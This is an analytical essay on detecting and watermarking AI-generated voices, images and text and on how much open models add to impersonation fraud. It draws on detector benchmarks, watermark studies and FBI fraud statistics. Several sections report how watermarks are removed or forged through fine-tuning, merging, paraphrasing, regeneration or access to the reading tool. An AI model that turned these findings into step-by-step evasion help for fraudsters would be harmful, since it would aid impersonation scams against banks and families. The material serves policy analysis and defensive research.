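The available telephone results are much worse. Many are reported as equal error rates. This is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings, and random guessing gives 50%. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) reports that the equal error rate of a detector called AASIST rose from 1.7% on familiar kinds of fake speech to 23.7% on unfamiliar ones, and to 46.7% when the unfamiliar fakes also passed through an ordinary telephone line. A much simpler detector, which used only four measurements of the voice, did worse than AASIST on familiar fakes but never exceeded 25% under any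 kind of phone compression. These recordings date from 2021, so they are better evidence of the effect of telephones than of how detectors handle the newest clones.

More recent work also finds that compression makes detectors less accurate. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's equal error rate on recordings from the internet rose from 8.3% to 25.1% under heavy compression. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found the same trend in several detectors and identified two causes. Some compression makes genuine speech look generated, and some removes the traces that reveal a fake, so adjusting the detection threshold cannot fix both.

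Better training also improves detection over the telephone. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* trained detectors on fake speech played through real telephone networks. This raised accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and by 57% on a real-world test, more than using larger detectors did. Telephone detection is therefore likely to improve, but no published result yet shows a detector that works well on current voice clones over an ordinary call.

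### One million telephone calls

In the earlier bank example, one alarm in twelve was correct. If cloned voices were ten times rarer, 1,000,000 calls would include 100 fakes. The same detector, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests above. Pindrop, a well-known commercial detector, scored 95% on the Podonos test.

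| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 90% caught, 1% false positives | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Neural Defend on clean clips: almost all caught, 0.1% false positives | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Pindrop on clean clips: 96.3% caught, 6.2% false positives | 96 | about 62,000 | 0.15% |
| The four-measurement detector on compressed calls: 75% caught, 25% false positives | 75 | about 250,000 | 0.03% |

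A detector that catches 90 of the fakes can flag only 90 genuine callers if half its alarms are to be correct, which is a false positive rate of about 0.009%. The Podonos test is too small to show that a detector is this good. It has 2,262 genuine clips, and a detector that flagged none of them might still have a false positive rate of 0.13%, because zero errors in *n* trials gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate of 0.009%, a test would need more than 33,000 genuine recordings without a false alarm.

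The bank can do much better by using other information to narrow down which calls it checks. Suppose that 80 of the 100 fraudsters ask for a large transfer to a new account, and that only 10,000 callers in total make such a request. The original detector, with its 1% false positive rate, would catch 72 of the fakes and flag 99 honest customers, so about two alarms in five would be correct. Calling back those 171 people is manageable.

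A regulator that made release depend on reliable detection would have to say what the detector is for before setting an acceptable error rate.

### Closed generators are hard to detect too

The image tests don't show that closed generators are easier to detect than open ones, as we would expect if openness made detection harder. In Hashmi and colleagues' test, the twenty detectors averaged 65.8% on the closed GPT Image-2 and 70.1% on the open HiDream-O1, both from 2026. In the comparison of 33 generators, the best score was 76.4% on GPT Image-2 and 83.4% on Z-Image, a recent open model.

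Ren and colleagues name five generators that were especially hard to detect. Four are closed: Adobe's Firefly v4 (18% average accuracy), Google's Imagen 4 (19%), Midjourney v7 (24%) and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (31%). The fifth, Flux Dev (21%), is open. The detectors did much better on Stable Diffusion 1.4, another open model, averaging 73%.

This does not prove that closed generators are harder to detect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is older than the other five, and its pictures are common in detectors' training data. A fair comparison would match open and closed generators by age and quality, then run the same detectors on both. None of these studies did that. The Podonos leaderboard includes both kinds of generator and could provide such a comparison for speech, but Podonos does not publish results for each generator.

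Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that openness is the main reason detectors fall behind. Detectors fail on generators they were not trained on, and this affects a newly released generator whether it is open or closed.

### How public weights help people who build detectors

OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 suggested that samples can be enough to train a detector, and newer work on images supports this, even for closed generators. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on scientific figures made with closed generators from Google and OpenAI. The best existing detector scored 53.7%. After researchers trained the detectors on figures from both generators, the best one averaged 95.6%. *Fleet* (2026) reports near-perfect detection with ten sample pictures from each generator, including closed ones.

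A university building a detector can do more with a generator's weights than with samples of its output. A closed service can charge for each picture or recording, limit how many a customer makes, and change the generator without notice. With an open model, the university pays only for computing power, and it can choose every setting and make new examples whenever it improves the detector. It can also pass the examples through telephone networks or compression programs to imitate what a bank would receive.

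The certification test has to run a generator in reverse, which outsiders can do only with the weights. Hashmi and colleagues write that public weights help defenders calibrate the test against stronger generators, while private weights leave "an unavoidable coverage gap". Output from a capable closed generator might pass the test because nobody could add that generator to the list the test covers.

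These advantages depend on somebody retraining the detectors. The poor scores of open-source speech detectors suggest that people often keep using detectors trained on old data long after newer generators are available. Commercial companies seem to retrain more often, but they don't necessarily share their detectors with a small bank or a local newspaper.

### How open models make detection harder

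An altered version of an open model may effectively be a new generator for a detector. Hashmi and colleagues showed how much small alterations matter by testing two versions of FLUX.1 and one of FLUX.2 that other people had modified with add-ons.

All three add-ons made detection harder on average. The twenty detectors averaged 67.8% on the original FLUX.1, but 64.1% and 63.7% on the modified versions. For FLUX.2, the average fell from 68.9% to 62.3%. Some detectors fell much further. OmniAID dropped from 89.5% to 57% with one FLUX.1 add-on, and SICA from 95% to 70.5% with the FLUX.2 one. FerretNet, however, improved with all three. As far as these results show, the people who made the add-ons mostly wanted more realistic pictures and weren't trying to avoid detection.

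This is the best evidence in these tests that openness itself contributes to the problem. The effect is moderate and was measured on three add-ons, with 200 pictures each. But an open model may have thousands of modified versions, and nobody can collect samples from those that people keep private. The provider of a closed service may also offer customised versions, but it knows about them and can give detector builders samples of each.

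When outside detectors fail on a closed generator such as GPT Image-2, the provider's logs, watermarks or signed metadata may still identify its output. An open model running on a private computer may provide none of these.

If a regulator blocked every new model whose output existing detectors missed, it would block many new generators, open or closed, because detector builders would not have had time to train on their output. Testing after the detectors had been retrained on early samples would be a fairer test of the original model, but the developer cannot supply samples from versions that other people have yet to make.

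## Whether an open model can carry a mark that lasts

Detectors need time to adapt to a new generator, but a watermark can work from the first day because the developer prepares it before release. An open model's watermark may not last, though, because users can change the model and other people can edit, compress or re-record its output.

### Two places to put the mark

Users of an open model can easily leave out watermarking code that runs separately from the model. In the original release of Stable Diffusion, the watermark depended on a single line of such code, as Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature*.

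A mark trained into the weights can't simply be switched off, but changes to the model or its output can still erase it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) uses "durability" for a mark's ability to survive changes to the model and "robustness" for its ability to survive changes to the output. A mark on an open model needs both, while one on a closed service needs only robustness.

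### How a tool reads a watermark

Stable Signature, by Fernandez and colleagues, hides a code of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in every picture the model generates. A reading tool extracts 48 bits from any picture, marked or not, and counts how many match the developer's code. In an unmarked picture, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 24 will match. The tool has to accept fewer than 48 matches as a sign of the mark, because cropping or compression may flip some of the bits.

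Suppose the tool accepts a picture if at least 41 bits match. There are 2^48 possible codes, and 87,825,941 of them differ from the developer's code in seven places or fewer. The chance that an unmarked picture passes is therefore

87,825,941 / 2^48 ≈ 0.00000031,

or about 3 in 10 million. The calculation assumes that the bits from unmarked pictures behave like independent coin tosses. At first they didn't, and Fernandez and colleagues had to correct the reading tool.

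Few detectors have a false positive rate this low. In the earlier example of a million phone calls, a voice watermark as reliable as the 48-bit code would flag fewer than one unmarked voice on average.

The rate of false matches rises if the tool has to check many codes, for example to find out which of 1,000 customers made a picture. With the threshold still at 41, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least one code is about 3 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 44 brings the chance below one in a million, but the tool then misses more marked pictures that someone has edited.

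### Marks for images and speech

Stable Signature works with image generators that create a compressed version of a picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The researchers first trained a tool to recover hidden codes from pictures, even after cropping and compression. They then fine-tuned the decoder until the tool found a chosen code in the decoder's output. The fine-tuning took about a minute on one graphics card.

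The tool recognised 99% of unedited pictures from the marked generator when its threshold was set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion. It recognised 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65% after cropping, brightening and JPEG compression together.

Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the model, but found it difficult without spoiling the pictures. A year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that they had removed it by fine-tuning and kept the visual quality.

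AI editing can also destroy the mark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Stable Signature, which uses a 48-bit mark. After an AI program edited a picture from a written instruction, 56% of the bits (about 27) were correct. After a program regenerated the picture, 63% (about 30) were correct. Both results are close to chance and far below a threshold of 41 bits. When the program redrew only part of the picture, about 43 bits were correct, which is above that threshold.

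GenPTW, a newer mark that is also part of the generation process, kept about 97% or more of its 64 bits in the same kinds of test. But these tests altered the pictures, not the model, so they give little evidence of whether GenPTW would survive fine-tuning. *BitMark* (2025) describes an image mark that withstood every removal method in its tests. The mark is added while the generator runs and needs no retraining, so users of an open model could leave it out. However, other generators trained on pictures with this mark began to produce it themselves, so developers might be able to put it into the weights this way.

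*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermarking system for speech. One network adds a faint signal to finished audio, hidden beneath louder sounds at similar frequencies, and a second network detects it. The researchers trained the two together while altering the audio with noise, echo, filters, speed changes and MP3 compression. The second network classifies each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio separately, so it can detect a few cloned words inside a genuine recording. Listeners rated the quality of the marked speech 77 out of 100 and the originals 80.

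San Roman and colleagues report nearly perfect detection after a wide range of edits. Some of those edits resemble parts of a phone call or a re-recording, but the training did not include a real example of either. When a fraudster plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a phone, the audio goes through several such changes at once, and surviving each one separately doesn't show that the mark would survive them together.

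AudioSeal is separate code, so in an open voice model it would protect only the output of users who left it switched on.

### Marks that language models learn

The most detailed tests of durability involve text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common watermark from 2023, a secret key divides the possible tokens into "green" ones and the rest, and the program that picks each token slightly favours the green ones. If a quarter of all tokens are green, an ordinary passage of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones, and a marked passage contains noticeably more.

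Users of an open model can pick tokens without the watermarking rule that favours "green" tokens. In 2024, researchers therefore trained a model to imitate a watermarked one until it favoured green tokens by itself.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether this and other marks survive the changes people commonly make to open models. They marked Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, altered it in various ways and had each version continue 100 news passages. They set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked text. For the learned mark, it recognised 99% of the continuations from the unaltered model, and almost as many after the researchers stored the weights less precisely to save memory.

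Larger changes to the model weakened the mark much more. Merging the model equally with its unmarked original reduced detection to 50%, though this is a harsher test than most real merges. Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages reduced detection to 35% after 500 steps and 22% after 2,500. Detection of the best of the other marks fell to 48% after 500 steps. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems weakened the mark less in news passages, but the mark faded more in mathematical writing.

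This fine-tuning was not designed to remove the watermark. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could erase the watermark without knowing it was there. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face as evidence that sharing edited versions is common.

More training on marked text makes a mark more durable. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, researchers increased this training from 40 million tokens to about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web pages, the detection tool recognised 63% of the model's text, compared with 47% with the shorter training, at a false positive rate of 1%. Training a large model this way would be expensive.

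Later methods achieve more with less training. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model and the reading tool's pattern together, so that the tool looks for the pattern the model has actually learned. It also trains the model to resist the kind of change that makes it lose the mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tool recognised 92% of the text at first and 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 22% at that point for the best earlier method tested. After 1,500 steps, it recognised only 17%. Rewriting also weakened the mark, and the tool recognised 32% of the text after another language model had rephrased it once.

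*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which scores each possible token. Its mark chooses among several green lists according to the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to select the same list. The tool recognised 91% of paraphrased text from Llama 2 and 79% from Mistral. The researchers then trained the marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, as developers do to turn a text generator into a chatbot. The mark remained in nearly all its news passages but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. The lower figure matters more for a chatbot, since people use it to get answers.

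The table shows how often the tools recognised marked text. The studies used different models, training data and false positive rates, so the table does not rank the tools.

| Study and model | False positive rate | Unaltered | Weights stored in 4 bits | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, Llama 2 | 5% | 99% | 98–99% | 22% (web pages, 2,500 steps) |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 | 1% | 92% | 79–91% | 17% (mathematics, 1,500 steps) |
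| Bakshi and colleagues, Llama 2 | 1% | over 99% | 100% | 70% (instructions, tested on answers) |

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first mark for open text models designed specifically to survive merging, and tests it on repeated merges of several fine-tuned models.

OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original, unmarked weights secret, so it cannot help with models whose weights are already public. A law could require such marks in future models, but existing models would remain available without them.

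Learned marks might also work for voices. Models such as ZONOS3-Mini predict a sequence of sound codes much as a language model predicts tokens, so a developer could try to train one to favour certain codes. Xue and colleagues did something similar with an image generator that predicts picture codes, and recognised 90% of its pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. A voice mark would also have to survive the conversion from codes to sound and then transmission over a phone line.

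### What theory says about permanent marks

Two theoretical papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether a watermark can be permanent. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the content significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible, even if the reading tool is secret, under two assumptions:

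- The attacker can judge whether an altered response to a prompt is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good responses.

The proof relies on the fact that a watermark with few false positives can cover only a small share of all good responses. The attacker needs to reach only one good response that is unmarked, and it does not have to mean the same as the original. For example, a student who wants to cheat will accept any essay that would get the same grade.

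A fraudster has less room to alter a recording, because it must still sound like a particular person asking for money. But there are many ways to say the same sentence in the same voice, so the theorem could also apply to cloned speech. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

They also removed three text watermarks in practice. The average detection score for each fell below the threshold that would flag 5% of ordinary text, and GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the altered versions. The attacker in the theorem needs no access to the weights, so the result applies to closed services too. It is a reason to doubt all watermarks, but it doesn't show that those in open models are weaker.

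Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, prove that a more restricted attacker cannot remove their mark without degrading the model. The mark is a small random amount added to the score of each token in the last layer, which makes the model use some tokens slightly more often. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The attacker doesn't know the original model. Their best guess is the marked model, with errors that follow a normal distribution around it.
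- A model's quality falls as it moves further from the original.
- To remove the mark from the model's text, the attacker changes only the added amounts in the last layer.
- The text is varied and long enough for the tool to read, about 300 tokens in the experiments.

Under these assumptions, removing the mark requires changing the model by nearly √n times as much as the developer did, where n is the number of possible tokens. For a model with 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, though the theorem doesn't give an exact factor. In experiments on two OPT language models, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

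The two theorems are compatible because they concern different attackers. The attacker in the first can rework the text freely, while the one in the second can make only a narrow kind of change to the model and has limited knowledge of what good text looks like. People who fine-tune a model have neither limit, because they change many weights and use new examples of good text. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a model carrying this mark on web pages, detection fell from 98% to 24% after 500 steps. They also say that popular open models have no place for these amounts in their last layer, so a developer would have to add one, and that addition would make the mark easy to find and remove.

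Christ and colleagues accept that no watermark can stop someone who can train a good model of their own. An attacker doesn't need to train one if a good unmarked model is available for download.

### Who should be able to use the reading tool

Even a durable mark is useless to people who cannot check for it. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, describe a dilemma: if everyone can use a detection tool, people who make fakes can use it to find out which ones it misses. If only a few companies can use it, journalists, courts and human rights groups must do without, especially in poorer countries. They list six levels of access, from the most open to the most restricted:

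1. Anyone can get the source code, the training data and the program.
2. People can run the program on their own computers but cannot see how it works.
3. Anyone can submit items to an online service.
4. Only vetted users can submit items, and the operator watches for suspicious patterns of use.
5. People without access can ask an organisation that has it to check an item for them.
6. Only the developer can use the tool.

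The problem Stray and colleagues describe for fake-detection tools in general also applies to watermarks. Fernandez and colleagues found that someone with the Stable Signature reading tool could remove the mark with less damage to the picture than someone without it. That person could also add the mark to a genuine picture. Forged marks could do more harm than missing ones, since a politician caught in an authentic recording could have a mark added to a copy and dismiss the recording as fake. Keeping the tool secret may not prevent removal or forgery. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of one family of image watermarks in which a single marked picture was enough to remove or imitate the mark.

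OpenMarkX and OpenStamp propose that the developer keep the means of reading the mark private, although the developer could let others submit text to an online service. This makes it harder to provide the free public tool that Knott and colleagues proposed. An online service with usage limits is a reasonable compromise, but it will frustrate some honest users.

OpenAI limits requests to its service for checking its image watermark and doesn't let other programs connect to it. Because of this, Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, needed about four days to check 400 pictures. These limits slow down anyone trying to learn how to evade the tool, but they would also slow down a newsroom with thousands of pictures to check.

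The results were encouraging for a mark on a closed service. The tool flagged none of 200 genuine photographs. It found the mark in 36 of 200 pictures that people had posted on the social network X as the work of OpenAI's GPT Image-2. All 36 were among the 55 pictures dated 25 April 2026 or later, and OpenAI apparently began marking its pictures on that date. X had removed the signed metadata from every picture, so the watermark was the only deliberate mark of origin left.

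Stray and colleagues suggest training and vetting more organisations and letting others refer items to them. Referral suits a newspaper that can wait a day before publishing a video, but it wouldn't help a bank that has to decide on a transfer while the caller is on the line. The bank would need direct access as a vetted user, and with open models it might need that access from many developers.

### What a removable mark is still worth

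A mark that skilled users can remove may still help detect output from careless ones. Zhang and colleagues mention other uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping generated material out of training data for new models or making cheating and disinformation harder.

Watermarks may also help more against fraud than this suggests, because they cause so few false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million callers to a bank are fraudsters with cloned voices, and only 20 of them use an unaltered marked model whose mark survives the phone line. A tool as reliable as the 48-bit example would catch those 20 and flag almost no genuine callers. The detector in the earlier example would catch 90 fraudsters but also flag 9,999 other callers. The bank could use the watermark tool on every call with little inconvenience to customers, though it would miss 80 of the 100 fraudsters.

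A watermark shows only that a machine produced the voice, not that the caller is lying. If a bank detects the mark in 20 fraudulent calls and in about 1,000 calls from honest customers who use synthetic voices, perhaps because they lost their own to illness, only about 2% of its alarms will concern fraud. The bank should therefore respond to a mark with an extra identity check rather than block the call.

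The 20 fraudsters are also the ones who can most easily escape detection once banks start checking for marks. Hashmi and colleagues note that anyone can run an unmarked open generator, so switching to one takes no special skill.

Open models have a further weakness because people share altered copies. Removing a watermark from a closed service's recording affects only that recording, but when someone uploads an open model with its watermark removed, everyone who downloads that copy produces unmarked output, including the careless users whom the watermark was supposed to catch. Hosting platforms could reduce this problem by generating samples from popular modified versions and asking the original developer to check them for the mark. They could then label or remove the versions that have lost it, although private copies would continue to circulate.

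## How much open models add to impersonation fraud

Criminals can avoid watermarks, and detectors miss many new fakes. How much this should count against releasing a voice or face model depends on how much lower fraud losses would be without open models. The FBI's internet crime statistics are a good place to start because they cover about a million complaints and record how many mention AI, though they don't measure that difference in losses.

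### What the FBI counted in 2025

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims of internet crime filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million. Typically, a criminal contacts someone through a text message or a dating app, gains their trust and persuades them to put money into a fake trading platform. According to the FBI, criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of these conversations at once, and use generated videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives to advertise fake investment clubs. Only the videos and voices imitate real people, and the FBI does not say how much of the $632 million involved them.

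The table compares losses in complaints that mention AI with all reported losses for six types of crime. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to make a company send money.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
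| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Business email compromise, fake support and government impersonation all depend on posing as someone the victim trusts. Together they cost victims almost $6 billion, but complaints that mention AI account for only $57 million of that, or slightly less than 1%. The best-known use of voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and the FBI puts losses from these scams at just over $5 million.

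The breakdown by type of crime is incomplete. Its categories add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI, and to about $799 million of the $893 million.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of some of the harm. Extortion was the second most common category among complaints that mentioned AI, with 1,764 complaints, but victims reported losing less than $3 million. In some employment scams, people disguise their voices during online job interviews. The FBI thinks they usually want access to the company's computer network, and the company may not be able to estimate the harm from that in dollars.

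### Why the figure could be too low or too high

Victims who think a cloned voice is real have no reason to mention AI when they report the crime, and many never report it. As clones improve, the FBI's count will miss a larger share of these frauds.

The FBI also concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved, because investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total and only $632 million of that had a reported link to AI. But the difference could also be mostly scams that did not use AI. According to the same report, organised gangs in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams by forcing trafficked people to work for them, so these gangs had plenty of people to write messages before chatbots could do it.

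The figure may also be too high, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. This includes complaints from victims who only suspect that a voice was artificial. It also seems to include complaints from people who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading robot", though the criminals may not have used any AI themselves. When criminals did use a generator, the whole loss counts as AI-related, however little the generator contributed.

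Other organisations sometimes present the figure as more precise than it is. AARP, which represents older Americans, describes the $893 million as losses tied to AI-related scams, including cloned voices in fake family emergencies and deepfakes in investment schemes. Readers could take this to mean that cloned voices and faces caused most of the losses, which the FBI's data cannot show.

The FBI did not record references to AI in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the one for 2025. It also does not distinguish open models from closed services, and victims could rarely say which kind the criminals had used.

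### Large cases and the tools behind them

Court cases and police investigations show in more detail how criminals use cloned voices and faces. They seldom reveal which program the criminals used.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee sent the criminals about HK$200 million ($25 million). The Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings. Neither the police nor Arup has publicly named the software.

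A fraud against the Italian private bank Fideuram initially took more than four times as much. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reports that the bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message in February 2026 that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong.

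Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing, which leaves roughly €6 million unaccounted for in the sources. Reuters does not identify the cloning tool. The cloned voice was only part of the deception, since the criminals also supplied eleven forged documents, according to the French article *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*.

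In November 2026, US prosecutors published charges accusing three men of stealing about $129 million by impersonating executives and lawyers. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the AI the men allegedly used "super intelligence", but Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the announcement does not name the tools. Police have arrested the men in Spain and Britain, but no court has yet tested the evidence.

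CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports on an indictment that accuses three men of targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

The Department of Justice also announced that it had disrupted a North Korean scheme called FaceStealer, which took more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. CaraComp's *Deepfake Videos and Voicemails* (2026) says the thieves deceived cryptocurrency workers in video calls, using prerecorded webcam footage and deepfakes of people the workers trusted. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, does not name the deepfake tool either. Genuine footage requires no generator, so the thieves may have carried out some of the thefts without one.

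Most criminals steal much less. The Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) reports that a Florida man impersonated a popular streamer, using AI to mimic the streamer's voice, and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. He was sentenced to 47 months in prison.

These cases suggest the FBI's figure for companies is too low. The three men allegedly took $129 million, over four times the $30 million the FBI recorded in 2025 for business email compromise with a reference to AI. The comparison is rough, since the alleged scheme lasted more than a year and some of its victims were outside the United States. But if one group took anything close to that amount, the American companies deceived by AI in 2025 probably lost more than $30 million in total.

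We can't tell from the cases whether criminals prefer open models or closed services, because investigators are more likely to identify the tool when it is a closed one. A closed provider can connect a recording with a customer's account. Cases like the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024, in which the person responsible used a closed service, are therefore probably overrepresented among those where the tool is known.

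The price of the tool hardly matters for the largest frauds. Criminals who forge eleven documents to steal €95 million can afford a subscription to a voice-cloning service, or an actor who can imitate voices. An open model would help them mainly because no provider could report them or hand over records to the police. A group that calls thousands of companies has more to gain from an open model, because heavy use of a closed service is expensive and gives the provider many chances to notice the fraud.

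### Growth figures from security companies

Companies that sell fraud protection often announce that deepfake attacks have increased by hundreds or thousands of percent. Such a percentage means little without the starting number of attacks. If a company finds two cloned voices in a million calls one year and 30 in a million the next, it can report an increase of 1,400%, even though cloned voices make up 0.003% of the calls.

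The real increase may also be smaller than the reported one. A company that improves its detector will find more clones even if criminals make no more of them, and its numbers will rise if it gains customers in industries that attract fraud. Many of these counts include failed attempts, in which nobody lost money. These companies also have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious.

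A large case can make a different risk seem greater, as in CaraComp's article. It warns that a scammer could clone a family member's voice from 30 seconds of audio, then cites the $400 million theft as a reason to worry. But professional thieves working for North Korea committed that theft, and they targeted cryptocurrency workers, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals impersonate family members.

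Even an accurate growth rate for deepfake fraud would not show how much open models contribute to it. Closed services have become better and cheaper over the same period, so the fraud could have grown without open models.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested whether listeners could recognise cloned speech. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same person, they thought both voices were the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to decide whether a voice was real or artificial, they correctly identified the artificial ones about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

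The researchers made the clones with ElevenLabs, a closed service, so the study shows that people can be fooled without an open model. Open models probably do about as well. ZONOS3-Mini scored almost the same as ElevenLabs for likeness on clean recordings, though the scores came from software, not listeners. If listeners also find the two about equally close to the real voice, a criminal gains little realism by choosing one over the other.

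The listeners in the experiment may have been better or worse at recognising a clone than the target of a real scam would be. They knew that some of the voices were artificial, whereas a person who answers the phone usually isn't thinking about AI. But they did not know the speakers. A mother may notice that her son would never use a certain phrase, although she may be too frightened to think about it.

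A more serious limitation is that recognising a voice does not by itself determine whether someone pays. Someone may believe the caller is their nephew and still refuse to send him money, and people often pay a stranger who claims to be a police officer. To find out how much a cloned voice adds to fraud, researchers have to measure what people do after they hear it.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by telephone), Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) built an automated caller that tried to talk 240 volunteers into revealing sensitive information. About half of them did. The experiment shows that software can carry out the whole conversation, but not that a cloned voice makes the call more effective, because the caller did not imitate anyone the volunteers knew. The volunteers also did not lose any of their own money.

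Automating calls could still matter more than cloning voices. A gang whose members speak poor English could use an ordinary synthetic voice to call people in fluent English, and could make far more calls than its members could themselves. A rule that restricted only the release of voice-cloning models would not prevent this, because the gang could use a model with a fixed set of voices.

### What paid cloning services prevent

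If closed services refused to clone voices without consent, open models would give criminals something they could not easily get elsewhere. In *AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined how well six paid or freely accessible services prevented cloning without consent. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, and had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed. Descript and Resemble AI had made it harder to clone someone's voice without their knowledge.

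Having to tick a box will not stop a fraudster. In 2025, therefore, most of these six services would have been about as useful to one as an open model, and they required no installation. This supports the view that open models added little to impersonation fraud at the time.

Safeguards have changed since then, and some providers are more careful than others. Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models, for example, require a consent check before they clone a voice. But fraudsters can move from a strict service to a laxer one, so the protection closed services provide depends largely on the services with the weakest checks.

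A service that does not check consent can still keep records, and their value depends on the type of fraud. The criminals who deceived Fideuram needed only one cloned voice, perhaps for a single call. They could have had the money and abandoned an account opened under a false name before an investigator asked the provider for its records. But a group calling thousands of companies would need cloned voices for many months. A provider could notice that one customer was cloning the voices of dozens of chief executives, and closing the account would interrupt the whole scheme.

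Open models probably add most to repeated frauds of moderate size. Someone planning a single very large fraud can justify the effort of deceiving a closed provider, while someone planning only one small fraud may find it easier to use a website than to install a model. This is an inference from the effort each option takes, and no published loss figures are available to test it.

### Impersonation that needs no AI

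Many criminals impersonate people whose voices the victim has never heard. The FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about scams in which criminals pose as technical support staff or government officials and send a courier to collect cash or gold. The victims lost $311.8 million, an average of $430,000 each. They did not know how the supposed employee or official sounded, so a cloned voice would not have made the call more convincing.

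The same is true of criminals who pretend to work in a bank's support department and then take over the customer's account. The FBI counted about 4,700 such complaints, with losses of $359.7 million. These callers are often believable because they have information about the victim, such as an account number, or because the victim's phone displays the bank's name.

Cloning is useful when the victim knows the voice or face, as in distress scams, frauds that impersonate a company's executives, and fake celebrity advertisements. Even in these cases, criminals have alternatives to cloning. A caller can pretend to be a crying grandson on a bad line, or claim to be the grandson's lawyer. Criminals can also send a message in an executive's name, as in the first step of the Fideuram fraud.

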